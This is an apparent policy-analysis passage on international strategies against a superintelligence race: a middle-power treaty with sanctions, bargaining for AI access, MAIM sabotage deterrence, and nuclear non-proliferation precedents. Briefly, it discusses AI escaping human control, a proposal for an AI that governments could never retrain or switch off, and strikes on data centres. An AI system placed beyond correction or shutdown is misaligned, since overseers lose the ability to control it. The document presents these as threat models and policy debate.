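The authors expect membership to grow because each new member raises the economic cost of staying out. Eventually the coalition might become large enough to divide the superpowers. If one of them joined, it would strengthen the sanctions on the other, which would then face isolation from the rest of the world. Each superpower would therefore have a reason to join before its rival did.

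A coalition of middle powers could put pressure on both the United States and China, but a treaty that applied the same rules to both would hurt the United States more, because export controls have already pushed China to start replacing foreign chips and machines. Leicht similarly thinks any worldwide slowdown would favour China, because American strategy is a large bet on advanced AI.

The superpower losing the race would have the stronger reason to join, since a freeze would prevent its defeat. If China joined first for that reason, Americans would probably see the treaty as a Chinese trap.

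### Who has to sign?

The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, a country could sign without having to punish anyone. This would let each government see how many others are willing to join before it takes any risk, and would prevent a small group from starting a fight it can't win.

Proposals for such coalitions tend to start with rich democracies. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, an article from the National University of Singapore, pins its hopes for AI safety on a "reluctant coalition" of middle-tier countries, and its list begins with Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy and the Nordic states. Suppose the whole European Union signed, along with five wealthy partners. Rounded estimates for 2025 from the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations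 give these totals:

| Signatory | GDP ($ trillion) | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21.1 | 450 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 70 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 123 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 40 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 52 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 27 |
| Total | 35.4 | 762 |
| World | 117 | 8,232 |
| Share of world | 30% | 9% |

The coalition easily passes the GDP test, which requires about $23.4 trillion, and produces more than the United States. But it needs 1,646 million people and has fewer than half that many. Adding more rich countries would barely help, since New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland have only about 20 million people combined. The coalition needs another 884 million people from elsewhere.

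| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six signatories above | 30% | 9% | No |
| The six and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The six, Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria | 32% | 19% | No |
| The six, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| The European Union and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | 7% | 3% | No |

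India could complete the coalition by itself. Without India or China, the six would need at least four of the world's other most populous countries. But India is far from certain to sign. It has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that the treaty lets the states that already had nuclear weapons keep them while forbidding everyone else to acquire them. That objection would have less force against a ban on superintelligence, which would also bind the United States and China once they joined. But India would still give up access to American AI before either country gave up anything.

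The last two rows show a weakness in the rule. The European Union and India could bring the treaty into force together, although ASML would be the only major chip chokepoint they controlled. The four places in the last row could stop most of the world's production of advanced chips, but they fall far short of both thresholds. Taiwan might not be able to sign, because most countries don't recognise it as a state. GDP and population measure how much a boycott would hurt in general, but an AI treaty would work better if it also counted members' share of chip production.

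Publishing the list of signatories would reassure hesitant governments, but it would also show Washington and Beijing which governments to pressure. With the six signed up, the United States could keep the treaty from taking effect by persuading India and one or two other large countries to stay out.

### Would the members hold together?

Leicht criticised the proposal in January 2026 in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He called it admirably honest because it spells out what a worldwide ban would take, which most campaigners never do. But he also called it an all-in strategy with no off-ramps, because a country that had cut off an ally's companies and threatened to sabotage its data centres could not easily return to normal relations. The United States could also offer a great deal to any member that left the coalition, and with such different politics among the members, some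 would be willing to consider the offer.

A member would stay in the coalition if *m* × *p* × *V* + *d* is greater than *c* + *b*. Here *m* is how much its membership raises the coalition's chance of success, *p* is its estimate of the chance that it will be destroyed if the race continues, and *V* is the value it places on its survival. The penalty the coalition would impose on it for leaving is *d*, the harm from foreign retaliation if it stays is *c*, and the reward the superpower would give it for leaving is *b*.

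Suppose a country's membership adds 1 percentage point to the coalition's chance of success, and its government puts *p* at 10 per cent and values survival at 50 years of national income. The benefit of staying is then 0.01 × 0.10 × 50, or 5 per cent of one year's income. If retaliation would cost 2 per cent and the superpower offers 1.5 per cent for leaving, staying costs 3.5 per cent in total, so the country stays. If the government puts *p* at only 2 per cent, the benefit falls to 1 per cent and the country leaves, unless the coalition would impose a penalty of at least 2.5 per cent.

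When a reader on the forum LessWrong raised the danger of defection, Amadori called it a good point and said the first version of the proposal had not addressed it. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. These might keep a doubtful member in, but they might also deter it from joining in the first place. Lighter penalties would attract more countries but make each one's threats less believable.

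Amadori thinks penalties matter less than what middle powers believe. He says they would need to believe deeply in the danger of extinction, or at least expect the United States or China to rule the world permanently. A government would be hard to bribe if it thought that even the best outcome of the race was the end of its own state. The arithmetic supports him, since a fivefold change in *p* outweighs most plausible bribes. The coalition would therefore be fragile until many more governments held such a belief, which few do today.

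Governments sometimes put aside serious differences. MIRI's *The Coalition* gives the examples of China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran, which fought on the same side against the Islamic State in Iraq. But Japan and the Islamic State were already seizing territory and killing people, while the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast.

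*The Closing Window* (2026) gives another reason to expect enforcement: leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to punish violators. This argument is stronger for the United States and China than for middle powers, which have little frontier AI to give up. A middle power would show more resolve by giving up American AI services, as the treaty requires.

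### American retaliation

Leicht thinks European governments already choose their disputes with Washington carefully because they fear retaliation. In the June interview he said that if allies tried to build their own frontier model, the United States could impose tariffs on unrelated goods, stop sharing intelligence, reduce its help to Ukraine, or withhold chips and the AI agents that programmers now rely on. An attempt to shut down American frontier projects would presumably provoke at least as much retaliation.

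Under the treaty, members would share the losses from retaliation. Amadori's critic on LessWrong replied that the United States could pressure members one at a time. Sharing losses would work fairly well against a tariff, since other members could buy the blocked goods or compensate the country that lost sales. It would do little for Estonia or Poland if the United States threatened to withdraw its troops, because the other members could not quickly replace those troops.

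Some of these alliances are already weakening. President Trump's attempts to take over Greenland left many Europeans less sure that NATO would protect them, and a country that expects little protection risks less by defying its protector. *The Closing Window* argues that looser alliances would make a deal between the United States and China harder to extend to other countries. Looser alliances would also make it easier for middle powers to defy the United States and China, but the middle powers would still disagree about which of the two was the bigger threat.

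The same critic objected that leaders in Washington or Beijing might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at lasting dominance if they believed superintelligence was two to five years away. Amadori thought the objection was reasonable and said it was why the treaty includes harsher measures and a right of self-defence. He would be surprised if the coalition formed early enough that it never had to use any of its penalties. In the worse cases, he hopes economic isolation would slow the superpowers long enough for middle powers to prepare a military threat, which he believes would have a good chance of working.

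The authors say the same of their treaty. Diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough early on, but once a superpower thinks victory is close, even complete isolation may fail. This is a serious weakness, because Amadori's reply leaves middle powers threatening force against nuclear-armed states just when those states are least willing to stop. If the fast forecasts are right, the treaty would probably reach that point almost as soon as it took effect.

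### Whose interests would it serve?

Leicht also objects that the plan asks governments to use scarce influence on a global mission while their own countries are short of money and struggling to keep their standing. He acknowledges that some campaigners regard preventing extinction as every nation's first interest. Even if they are right, he says, nobody has had much success persuading others of this.

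Miotti still makes that case in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), saying that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Amadori thinks campaigns could change public opinion, since most people don't know that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence. Amadori's second motive, the fear of permanent rule by a superpower, fits Leicht's standard better because it appeals directly to national independence. But a government that fears for its independence has other ways to protect it, such as buying weapons or bargaining for access to AI, and many would try those first.

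Leicht's last objection is that such proposals harm the cause of AI safety. He argues that foreign rules change American technology only when officials can work them out quietly, as happened with Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, and that AI is now too prominent for that. American campaigners already face accusations of importing European regulation, and a well-known plan to coerce the United States from abroad would make those accusations much easier to believe. He also worries that campaigners in middle powers who seem to put the world before their own country lose influence over practical questions such as defence against AI-assisted crime.

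Events since January only partly support him. Senator Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence in the United States itself, and more than 70 British legislators backed a ban without obviously damaging their reputations. But neither case involved threatening the United States, so they don't show how Americans would react to a coalition that did. Someone who accepts the six premises could also reply that a good reputation only helps if campaigners risk it before superintelligence arrives. That reply is fair if the treaty has a reasonable chance of working, but not if its only effect is to make quieter measures impossible.

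### Bargaining for access

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, wants middle powers to bargain with the United States instead of opposing it. It expects American companies to build superintelligence first and fears that the United States could end up producing, say, 99 per cent of world GDP. But for now the United States needs allies to stay ahead of China. Forethought argues that middle powers should help it and insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

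Access to AI systems might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates value only in combination with factories, workers, suppliers and customers, and most of those are outside the United States. If competition among several AI companies keeps prices low, much of the benefit could go to the countries where people use the systems.

Forethought suggests ways to make access harder to withdraw. Middle powers could host American data centres, use so much AI that losing them as customers would be expensive, and invest billions in the AI companies. They would also need a believable alternative, which could only be China. If the United States refused access and China offered it, they would threaten to send China their chips and chipmaking machines. Much later, they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy the equipment in American data centres if the United States broke its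 promise.

The second stage of the plan would begin when the United States was about to pull so far ahead that access no longer protected anyone. Middle powers would first ask for a pause. If they didn't get one, they would demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack other countries or interfere in their affairs, but they would not try to limit how rich Americans could become.

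Forethought acknowledges that the promise would bind the United States only if its government could never retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the same rule. Meeting that condition would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI. Inspectors would have to check how developers trained the system and judge whether the United States could ever defeat it, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. Because this stage requires people to give up control deliberately, it will alarm anyone who thinks superintelligence would escape human control.

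### Making the best of American AI

Leicht wants middle powers to prepare for AI's effects instead of trying to change how the superpowers develop it. Criminals and terrorists may attack rich countries with weak defences first, so he wants middle powers to fund technology that protects against such attacks. He also fears that income will shift from foreign workers to American AI companies, where the workers' governments cannot tax it. Countries that feel they are falling behind may start wars or, if they control part of the chip supply chain, try in desperation to halt AI development. He thinks trying to halt it would ruin their own economies, though he admits that these countries have leverage.

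*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their own economies and governments. In his June interview, Leicht says a country should build data centres quickly and offer them to American companies in exchange for access to every model sold in the United States. He would make these deals with companies rather than with Washington, because a company that has invested abroad will lobby against any attempt to cut its hosts off. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that this protection has limits, since Anthropic's foreign customers lost both models within days.

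Leicht thinks that if such deals fail, only a frontier model of their own would make middle powers secure. He estimates that it would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. His ideal group is the six signatories in the earlier table plus New Zealand, for whom $125 billion a year would be about 0.35 per cent of combined GDP. They would also need some three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States might refuse to release. In that case, he suggests that they threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips. He doubts that any of this will happen, because the project has no business case and no government would want to pay for it.

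Leicht's threat would use the same leverage as the treaty, so he doesn't reject all pressure on the United States. But his threat has a narrower purpose. The United States could meet the demand by selling some chips, and the countries making the threat would get something for themselves. Under the treaty, the United States would have to give up a technology that many of its leaders regard as essential to national power, so it would resist much longer.

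Other proposals also aim at independence rather than a ban. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends strategies that let each country shape AI to suit its own interests. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers shouldn't try to match the superpowers at everything or break off valuable partnerships, but need enough capacity to avoid depending on decisions made elsewhere. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a joint project and cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. People who accept that a superintelligence project anywhere endangers everyone would see a third frontier developer as an added danger.

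These alternatives protect a middle power from poverty, crime and foreign domination, which are the likelier problems if the sceptics are right about extinction. They would not save it from a superintelligence that nobody could control. Leicht takes loss of control seriously. He considers a ban on superintelligence too vague to put into practice and would rather forbid closed loops in which AI systems keep improving AI systems, because governments could hardly monitor such loops. But his plan gives middle powers no way to impose that rule on anyone.

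A government could try to prepare for both possibilities, though some of the preparations conflict. Hosting American data centres and buying shares in AI companies would improve its access to AI, but would also speed up the race and give its own investors a reason to oppose a ban. Controlling foreign takeovers of chip suppliers and advanced factories would help under either plan. Leicht recommends these controls because American buyers recognise the value of these firms sooner than their home governments do, and a country that lets them be sold now will have less to bargain with later.

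## Could threats of sabotage or attack deter a bid for superintelligence?

Middle powers would need a large coalition before they could seriously threaten a superpower, but the United States and China can already spy on each other's AI projects, hack them and, in a war, bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that this shared vulnerability could keep either country from racing to superintelligence. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

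### Why attack a rival's AI project?

A rival's superintelligence project could endanger a country whether or not the rival kept control of the system. If the rival lost control, everyone would be in danger. If it kept control, it could use the system to develop weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including ways to find nuclear submarines or intercept every incoming missile. The other country's nuclear arsenal might then no longer protect it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would make Russia feel safe.

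Hendrycks and colleagues expect a bid for dominance to go through an intelligence recursion, their term for AI research done entirely by AI. They consider a case where this makes progress only ten times faster, so that a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

A state that feared this could respond in stages. It would begin by spying on its rival to learn what it was building, then sabotage the rival's training runs without revealing that anyone had interfered. Next, it would launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, followed by physical attacks on the same targets, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Finally, the state could threaten things that have nothing to do with AI. Escalating in stages gives the target several chances to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether milder measures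 work before trying harsher ones, as MIRI points out.

Covert sabotage may fail to deter, though, because the target may not recognize it as a warning. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which helps a saboteur hide, but a government that blames a software fault for its failed run has no new reason to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff would need careful maintenance. They want the two countries to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war. They also want each country to get better at disabling AI projects by hacking, which would make missiles less necessary, and to build its large data centres far from cities. They would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only running a chatbot. Eventually the two countries might share a switch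 that could turn off dangerous projects on both sides.

Their oddest recommendation is that countries agree to limit how well they protect their largest AI projects. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. Each had worried that a country with good defences might feel safe enough to attack first. A data centre that nobody could sabotage would cause the same kind of fear.

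### A forecast and a recommendation

The paper mixes a claim about what states will do with advice about what they should do. The claim is that powerful states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance whether or not anyone signs a treaty. The advice is to keep their own projects vulnerable and organise the threats so that they don't lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that the two were hard to tell apart, and a defender of MAIM replying under their article agreed that the paper could have been clearer. The distinction matters because sabotage could be very likely and also disastrous, or it could be a sensible policy that no government has the nerve to adopt.

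Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later put numbers on the forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He gave a 70 per cent chance that Beijing would see an American monopoly on superintelligence as the end of China's power. If it did, he gave a 60 per cent chance of sabotage serious enough to set the Americans back six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would give way. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. The inputs are one researcher's guesses, and adding ten percentage points to each raises the result to 39 per cent, while subtracting ten lowers it to 15.

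China might also prefer to steal American models, which Wildeford and Delaney think it very likely could do. A country that can copy its rival's best system has less reason to blow up the data centre. The defender of MAIM replied that theft is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. That is a fair reply if the danger is American domination, but theft increases the risk of losing control of the system, since two countries would then have it.

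For the same reason, MAIM is more a delay than a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues want to hold off superintelligence until countries can develop it more openly and safely, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. Someone who wants nobody ever to build it could make the same threats, but the threats would have to work for much longer.

### How likely must failure be?

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make a bid for superintelligence. Let *q* be the chance that a rival stops it, *L* what it would lose if that happened, and *G* what it would gain by succeeding, with both measured against the result of holding back. The government holds back if

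*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *G*

which is the same as *q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

| Gain from success | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Half the loss | 33% |
| Equal to the loss | 50% |
| 3 times the loss | 75% |
| 10 times the loss | 91% |
| 100 times the loss | 99% |

The belief that superintelligence would confer a decisive advantage therefore weakens deterrence. A government that sees superintelligence as just another profitable industry might give up if it had a one-in-three chance of losing its investment, but one that expects to dominate the world permanently would accept much worse odds. Unfortunately, the same belief gives its rival a reason to threaten sabotage in the first place.

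The loss may also be smaller than it looks. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American think tank RAND, commented on the original paper in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They observed that a country loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival wrecks it. In the formula, *L* covers only what the country loses by trying and failing instead of giving up. If sabotage destroys only the project, *L* may be just the money spent before the attack.

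A rival can increase *L* by threatening other things that the government values. MIRI's essay distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades the target that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm to outweigh the benefits of success. Strategists often consider denial more stable. But MIRI argues that if sabotage can't guarantee failure, MAIM will have to rely on punishment, which makes a wider war more likely.

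Fear of extinction reduces the gain a government expects from completing the project. Let *e* be the chance that a completed superintelligence kills everyone and *X* how bad the government thinks that would be. The expected gain falls from *G* to (1 − *e*) × *G* − *e* × *X*. Suppose *L* is 1, *G* is 10 and *X* is 50. If *e* is 10 per cent, the gain falls to 4, and an 80 per cent chance of being stopped is enough to deter the government. If *e* is 20 per cent, the expected gain is negative, and the government should hold back even if nobody threatens it.

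Fear of extinction is a much better deterrent when each side expects the other to stop. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway faces a similar chance of extinction whatever it does, and racing at least gives it a chance of not being dominated. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in this position would accept a double-digit risk of losing control. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million.

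### Why nuclear deterrence is an imperfect guide

The calculation for a nuclear threat is similar, but the loss is far greater. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model of the race in which a state considering a nuclear first strike compares the prize, *V*, with the damage from retaliation, *D*. If *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be launched and *I* is the cost of the attack, the strike is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*. Ignoring *I*, this is the same as the earlier condition. If *π* is 1 per cent, the prize must be worth more than 99 times the damage from nuclear retaliation, and hardly any prize is worth that much.

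A state that fails in a bid for superintelligence might lose only some data centres. Under the model's assumptions, its rivals cannot punish it if it succeeds, so they have to act before then. A nuclear power, by contrast, can wait until an attack is under way before it retaliates.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. An attack crosses an obvious line, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive, and they would almost certainly reach their targets. The weapons don't act by themselves, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney think four of these are missing from MAIM and the other three are doubtful.

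Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test for MAIM, which relies on pre-emption, as in the American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The target doesn't need to know who sabotaged it either, because it has less reason to spend billions on a project it expects somebody to wreck. This is a good answer on retaliation and attribution, but it doesn't help a government that can't tell when to act or whether its attack will work.

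Nuclear weapons might also survive the arrival of superintelligence, political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The book is about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Fearon says a country can protect its missiles with decoys, unpredictable movements and control systems that aren't connected to any network. He adds that an attacker could never rehearse destroying them all, and that even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop someone from smuggling a bomb into a port.

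If Fearon is right, *G* is smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues think. That makes a bid easier to deter, but gives other countries less reason to risk a war over it. His argument barely covers a system that escapes its makers' control. Karl Mueller of RAND writes in the same book that leaders will act on what they believe about AI, right or wrong. He advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its army, though he notes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate when they need investors.

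### Can a rival see the bid coming?

The best-developed criticism of MAIM is that a rival's progress is hard to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress because better algorithms matter too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Chinese spies would have at least a dozen frontier developers to watch in the United States, while American spies would have to infiltrate companies with close ties to a secretive government.

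Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage the project needlessly, or it might overlook a new kind of model until China had already won. Suppose that 5 per cent of large AI projects are really bids for superintelligence, and that spies recognise 90 per cent of those but also wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

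False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country gains less by holding back if it may be attacked anyway. If *f* is the chance of an equally damaging attack on a country that has held back, the condition becomes (*q* − *f*) × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *G*. When *G* and *L* are equal and *f* is 20 per cent, the chance of stopping a real bid must exceed 60 per cent instead of 50. Worse, each government may strike first because it expects the other to.

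Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their plan at least includes inspections. They are right that governments would be suspicious of each other anyway. But MIRI points out that the plan is circular. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, yet it needs inspections to know which projects are dangerous. It could threaten other targets, such as ordinary industry, but that would look much more like blackmail.

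Spying may be enough for now to track a rival's progress, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. But even good access may not be enough, as METR's review inside Anthropic still left wide uncertainty about how fast the company was improving its models. A foreign agency with a few stolen messages would probably be less certain when it had to decide whether to attack.

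Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND book, instead thinks that the long period when nobody knows who is ahead is the most dangerous, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same book that speed already leads companies to neglect safety. Kreps's advice makes sense if the main danger is a war started by a misunderstanding, but a faster race also leaves less time to prevent a disaster caused by the technology itself.

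### Where is the line, and when is it too late?

Hendrycks and Khoja do offer a red line. They say other states would clearly be justified in disrupting a large fleet of AI systems that is designing the next generation without human help. But companies automate research gradually. A developer can let AI write more of its code this year and plan more of its experiments next year without taking any single step that looks worth a confrontation, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

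Drawing the line earlier creates a different problem. MIRI's essay explains that AI skills tend to improve together, so a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually also better at AI research. A state that threatened to sabotage every such model would be threatening much of the software industry. Developers may also find ways to make a model more capable after training it, so a country could cross the line without intending to.

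Defenders of MAIM reply that threats don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". If a target misjudges the limit, its rival can warn it with mild sabotage. These arguments are good when the target can easily stay well away from the limit. A country can avoid attacking the American power grid without giving up any of its everyday activities, but an AI company moves closer to automated research whenever it improves its products.

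Researchers also disagree about how much time a rival would have. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, in which AI reaches superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. No government could respond that quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, but even months may not be enough. If an intelligence explosion took six months, and a government needed three to notice it, two to agree on a response and one to carry it out, its attack would come just as the explosion ended.

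MIRI also asked why, apart from export controls, governments weren't already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Covert sabotage might leave no public trace, so its apparent absence is only weak evidence against the forecast, but deterrence works only if the target has heard the threats and believes them.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

MIRI's main example of sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI developer can return to a saved copy of its model made before the damage, and can often use a different set of chips. MIRI's essay also draws on its writer's experience of war games about superintelligence, in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other. He had not seen a game in which hacking, or even missile strikes, halted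 AI development. War games reflect the assumptions of the people who design them, but these suggest that informed players expect attacks to delay AI development rather than stop it.

A threat of delay is a weak deterrent against a government that can try again. Suppose a rival has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each attempt and the government makes five attempts. If the outcomes are independent, the rival has only a 33 per cent chance of stopping all five. To raise that to 91 per cent, it would need about a 98 per cent chance of stopping each one.

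Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to race. Threats make it spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research. If the threats are aimed at automated research, they may also push it towards safer methods. And a country that keeps fortifying its data centres after several warnings reveals its intentions, which would help others justify stronger action. These effects are plausible, but they fall short of deterrence, because both sides would still be racing, though more slowly and with more hostility.

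Sabotage could make commanders distrust an AI system, and repairs can't easily undo that distrust. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in an American system, or merely say that it had. If nobody could rule out tampering, American commanders might be afraid to use the system in a war, even if it worked perfectly. That fear could reduce the military value of winning the race, and so reduce *G*.

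### Hidden and fortified projects

A country could protect its project by putting the data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. That is probably too slow for a company trying to stay ahead this year. Cooling the data centre would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be harder still. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

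Wildeford and Delaney expect the problem to grow, because developers may learn to train models across many scattered sites. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that covert sabotage may become impossible as AI improves security and surveillance, and that states might then be able to threaten each other only with missiles. In that case, MAIM would lose the measures that made it seem relatively safe.

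Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to guard their models against theft by terrorists, but also to leave them vulnerable to sabotage by rival governments. A criminal gang may be able to exploit the same weaknesses as Chinese intelligence. Inspections and a shared off switch could give governments access without giving it to everyone else, but neither is in place.

Some RAND researchers recommend nearly the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival has little reason to try one. Mueller notes in his earlier chapter that backup sites and stronger defences don't threaten anyone the way missiles do. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends combining resilience with restraint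 and reassurance on both sides.

Which advice is better depends on what the project could build. If AI won't bring decisive power and the worst danger is a rival's panicked attack, resilience makes everyone safer. But if the project could produce a system that kills everyone, the rival's fear is reasonable, and resilience protects the project that most needs to be stopped.

### Would a nuclear power dare?

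The attacker also has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI industry, and China would then have to weigh the danger from American AI against that from American nuclear weapons.

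Suppose Beijing thinks an American project has a 20 per cent chance of ending China's independence, and that a missile strike would cut that to 10 per cent. If the strike also carries a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, it makes sense only to a government that would rather have a nuclear war than live under American domination. Hacking might reduce the danger by only 2 percentage points, but it would be much easier to justify if it carried a 0.1 per cent risk of nuclear war. Threats of milder action are therefore more believable, but less likely to stop a project.

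Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and his co-authors add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might take that risk again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in its rival's data centres. The threat of attack would therefore be most believable once an intelligence explosion was visibly under way, when little time would be left to act on it.

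Responding in kind wouldn't always deter an attacker either. Mueller says that a country losing the AI race might happily trade its rook for its opponent's queen. Russia, for example, has little frontier AI to lose if the Americans hack its data centres in return. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that countries with weak AI programmes might even prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals' AI projects or stealing their models. To deter such a country, the leader in AI would have to threaten something other than AI, which again makes escalation more likely.

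Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't create these dangers. They say that a country seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that a clear escalation ladder is safer than leaving frightened governments to improvise. They have a point, since a government that fears for its survival may attack whether or not anyone has written a doctrine for it. But they also expect and want other countries to become more accepting of sabotage. If those countries do, governments may use it against projects that don't threaten their survival, or to help their own companies.

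### What would make the threats credible and stable?

A workable threat needs a trigger that the rival can see and that nobody can avoid on the way to superintelligence. MIRI suggests using the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are visible long before AI takes over research, so governments would have months or years to argue and inspect before they had to attack anything. However, countries would also give up much useful AI, and both superpowers have already gone far past any early limit. Enforcing one would therefore require compellence, meaning threats that make them shut down existing facilities.

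The rival must also be able to keep stopping the project, because a government can rebuild after an attack. This is easiest while frontier AI depends on scarce chips and a few enormous sites. Better algorithms and training spread across many sites would make it harder, so a threat that is credible in 2026 may not be a few years later.

Threats can deter a country from racing to build superintelligence only if restraint is safer for it than racing. A country that stops needs good reason to expect that the sabotage will stop too, and that its rival isn't secretly continuing. That requires inspections and limits on both sides.

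Rewards for restraint would help deter a bid. If holding back brings a benefit *R*, such as trade or shared access to safe AI systems, the first condition becomes *q* × *L* + *R* > (1 − *q*) × *G*. If *G* is ten times *L* and the chance of stopping a bid is only 80 per cent, threats alone fail, but adding a benefit worth more than 1.2 times *L* would satisfy the condition. Mueller advises providing such benefits continuously and making them depend on good behaviour, since a country that has already collected its reward has less reason to keep its promise.

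Finally, leaders on both sides would have to doubt that winning the race would make them safer, either because they expected to lose control of the system or because they thought nuclear weapons would still protect their rival. Without that doubt, the gain from winning would be so large that the threat of sabotage would deter a bid only if sabotage were almost certain to stop it. The evidence so far suggests that sabotage would mostly cause delays.

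## What happened when states used sanctions and force against nuclear programmes?

Governments have tried for about 80 years to stop one another from building nuclear weapons. This is the longest record, for any technology, of the kind of pressure proposed against superintelligence. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today. Supporters of pressure think threats and sanctions explain much of the difference. Critics point to Iraq, which the United States invaded over weapons it no longer had, and North Korea, which built the bomb despite sanctions. Results varied so much between targets that both sides can find good examples.

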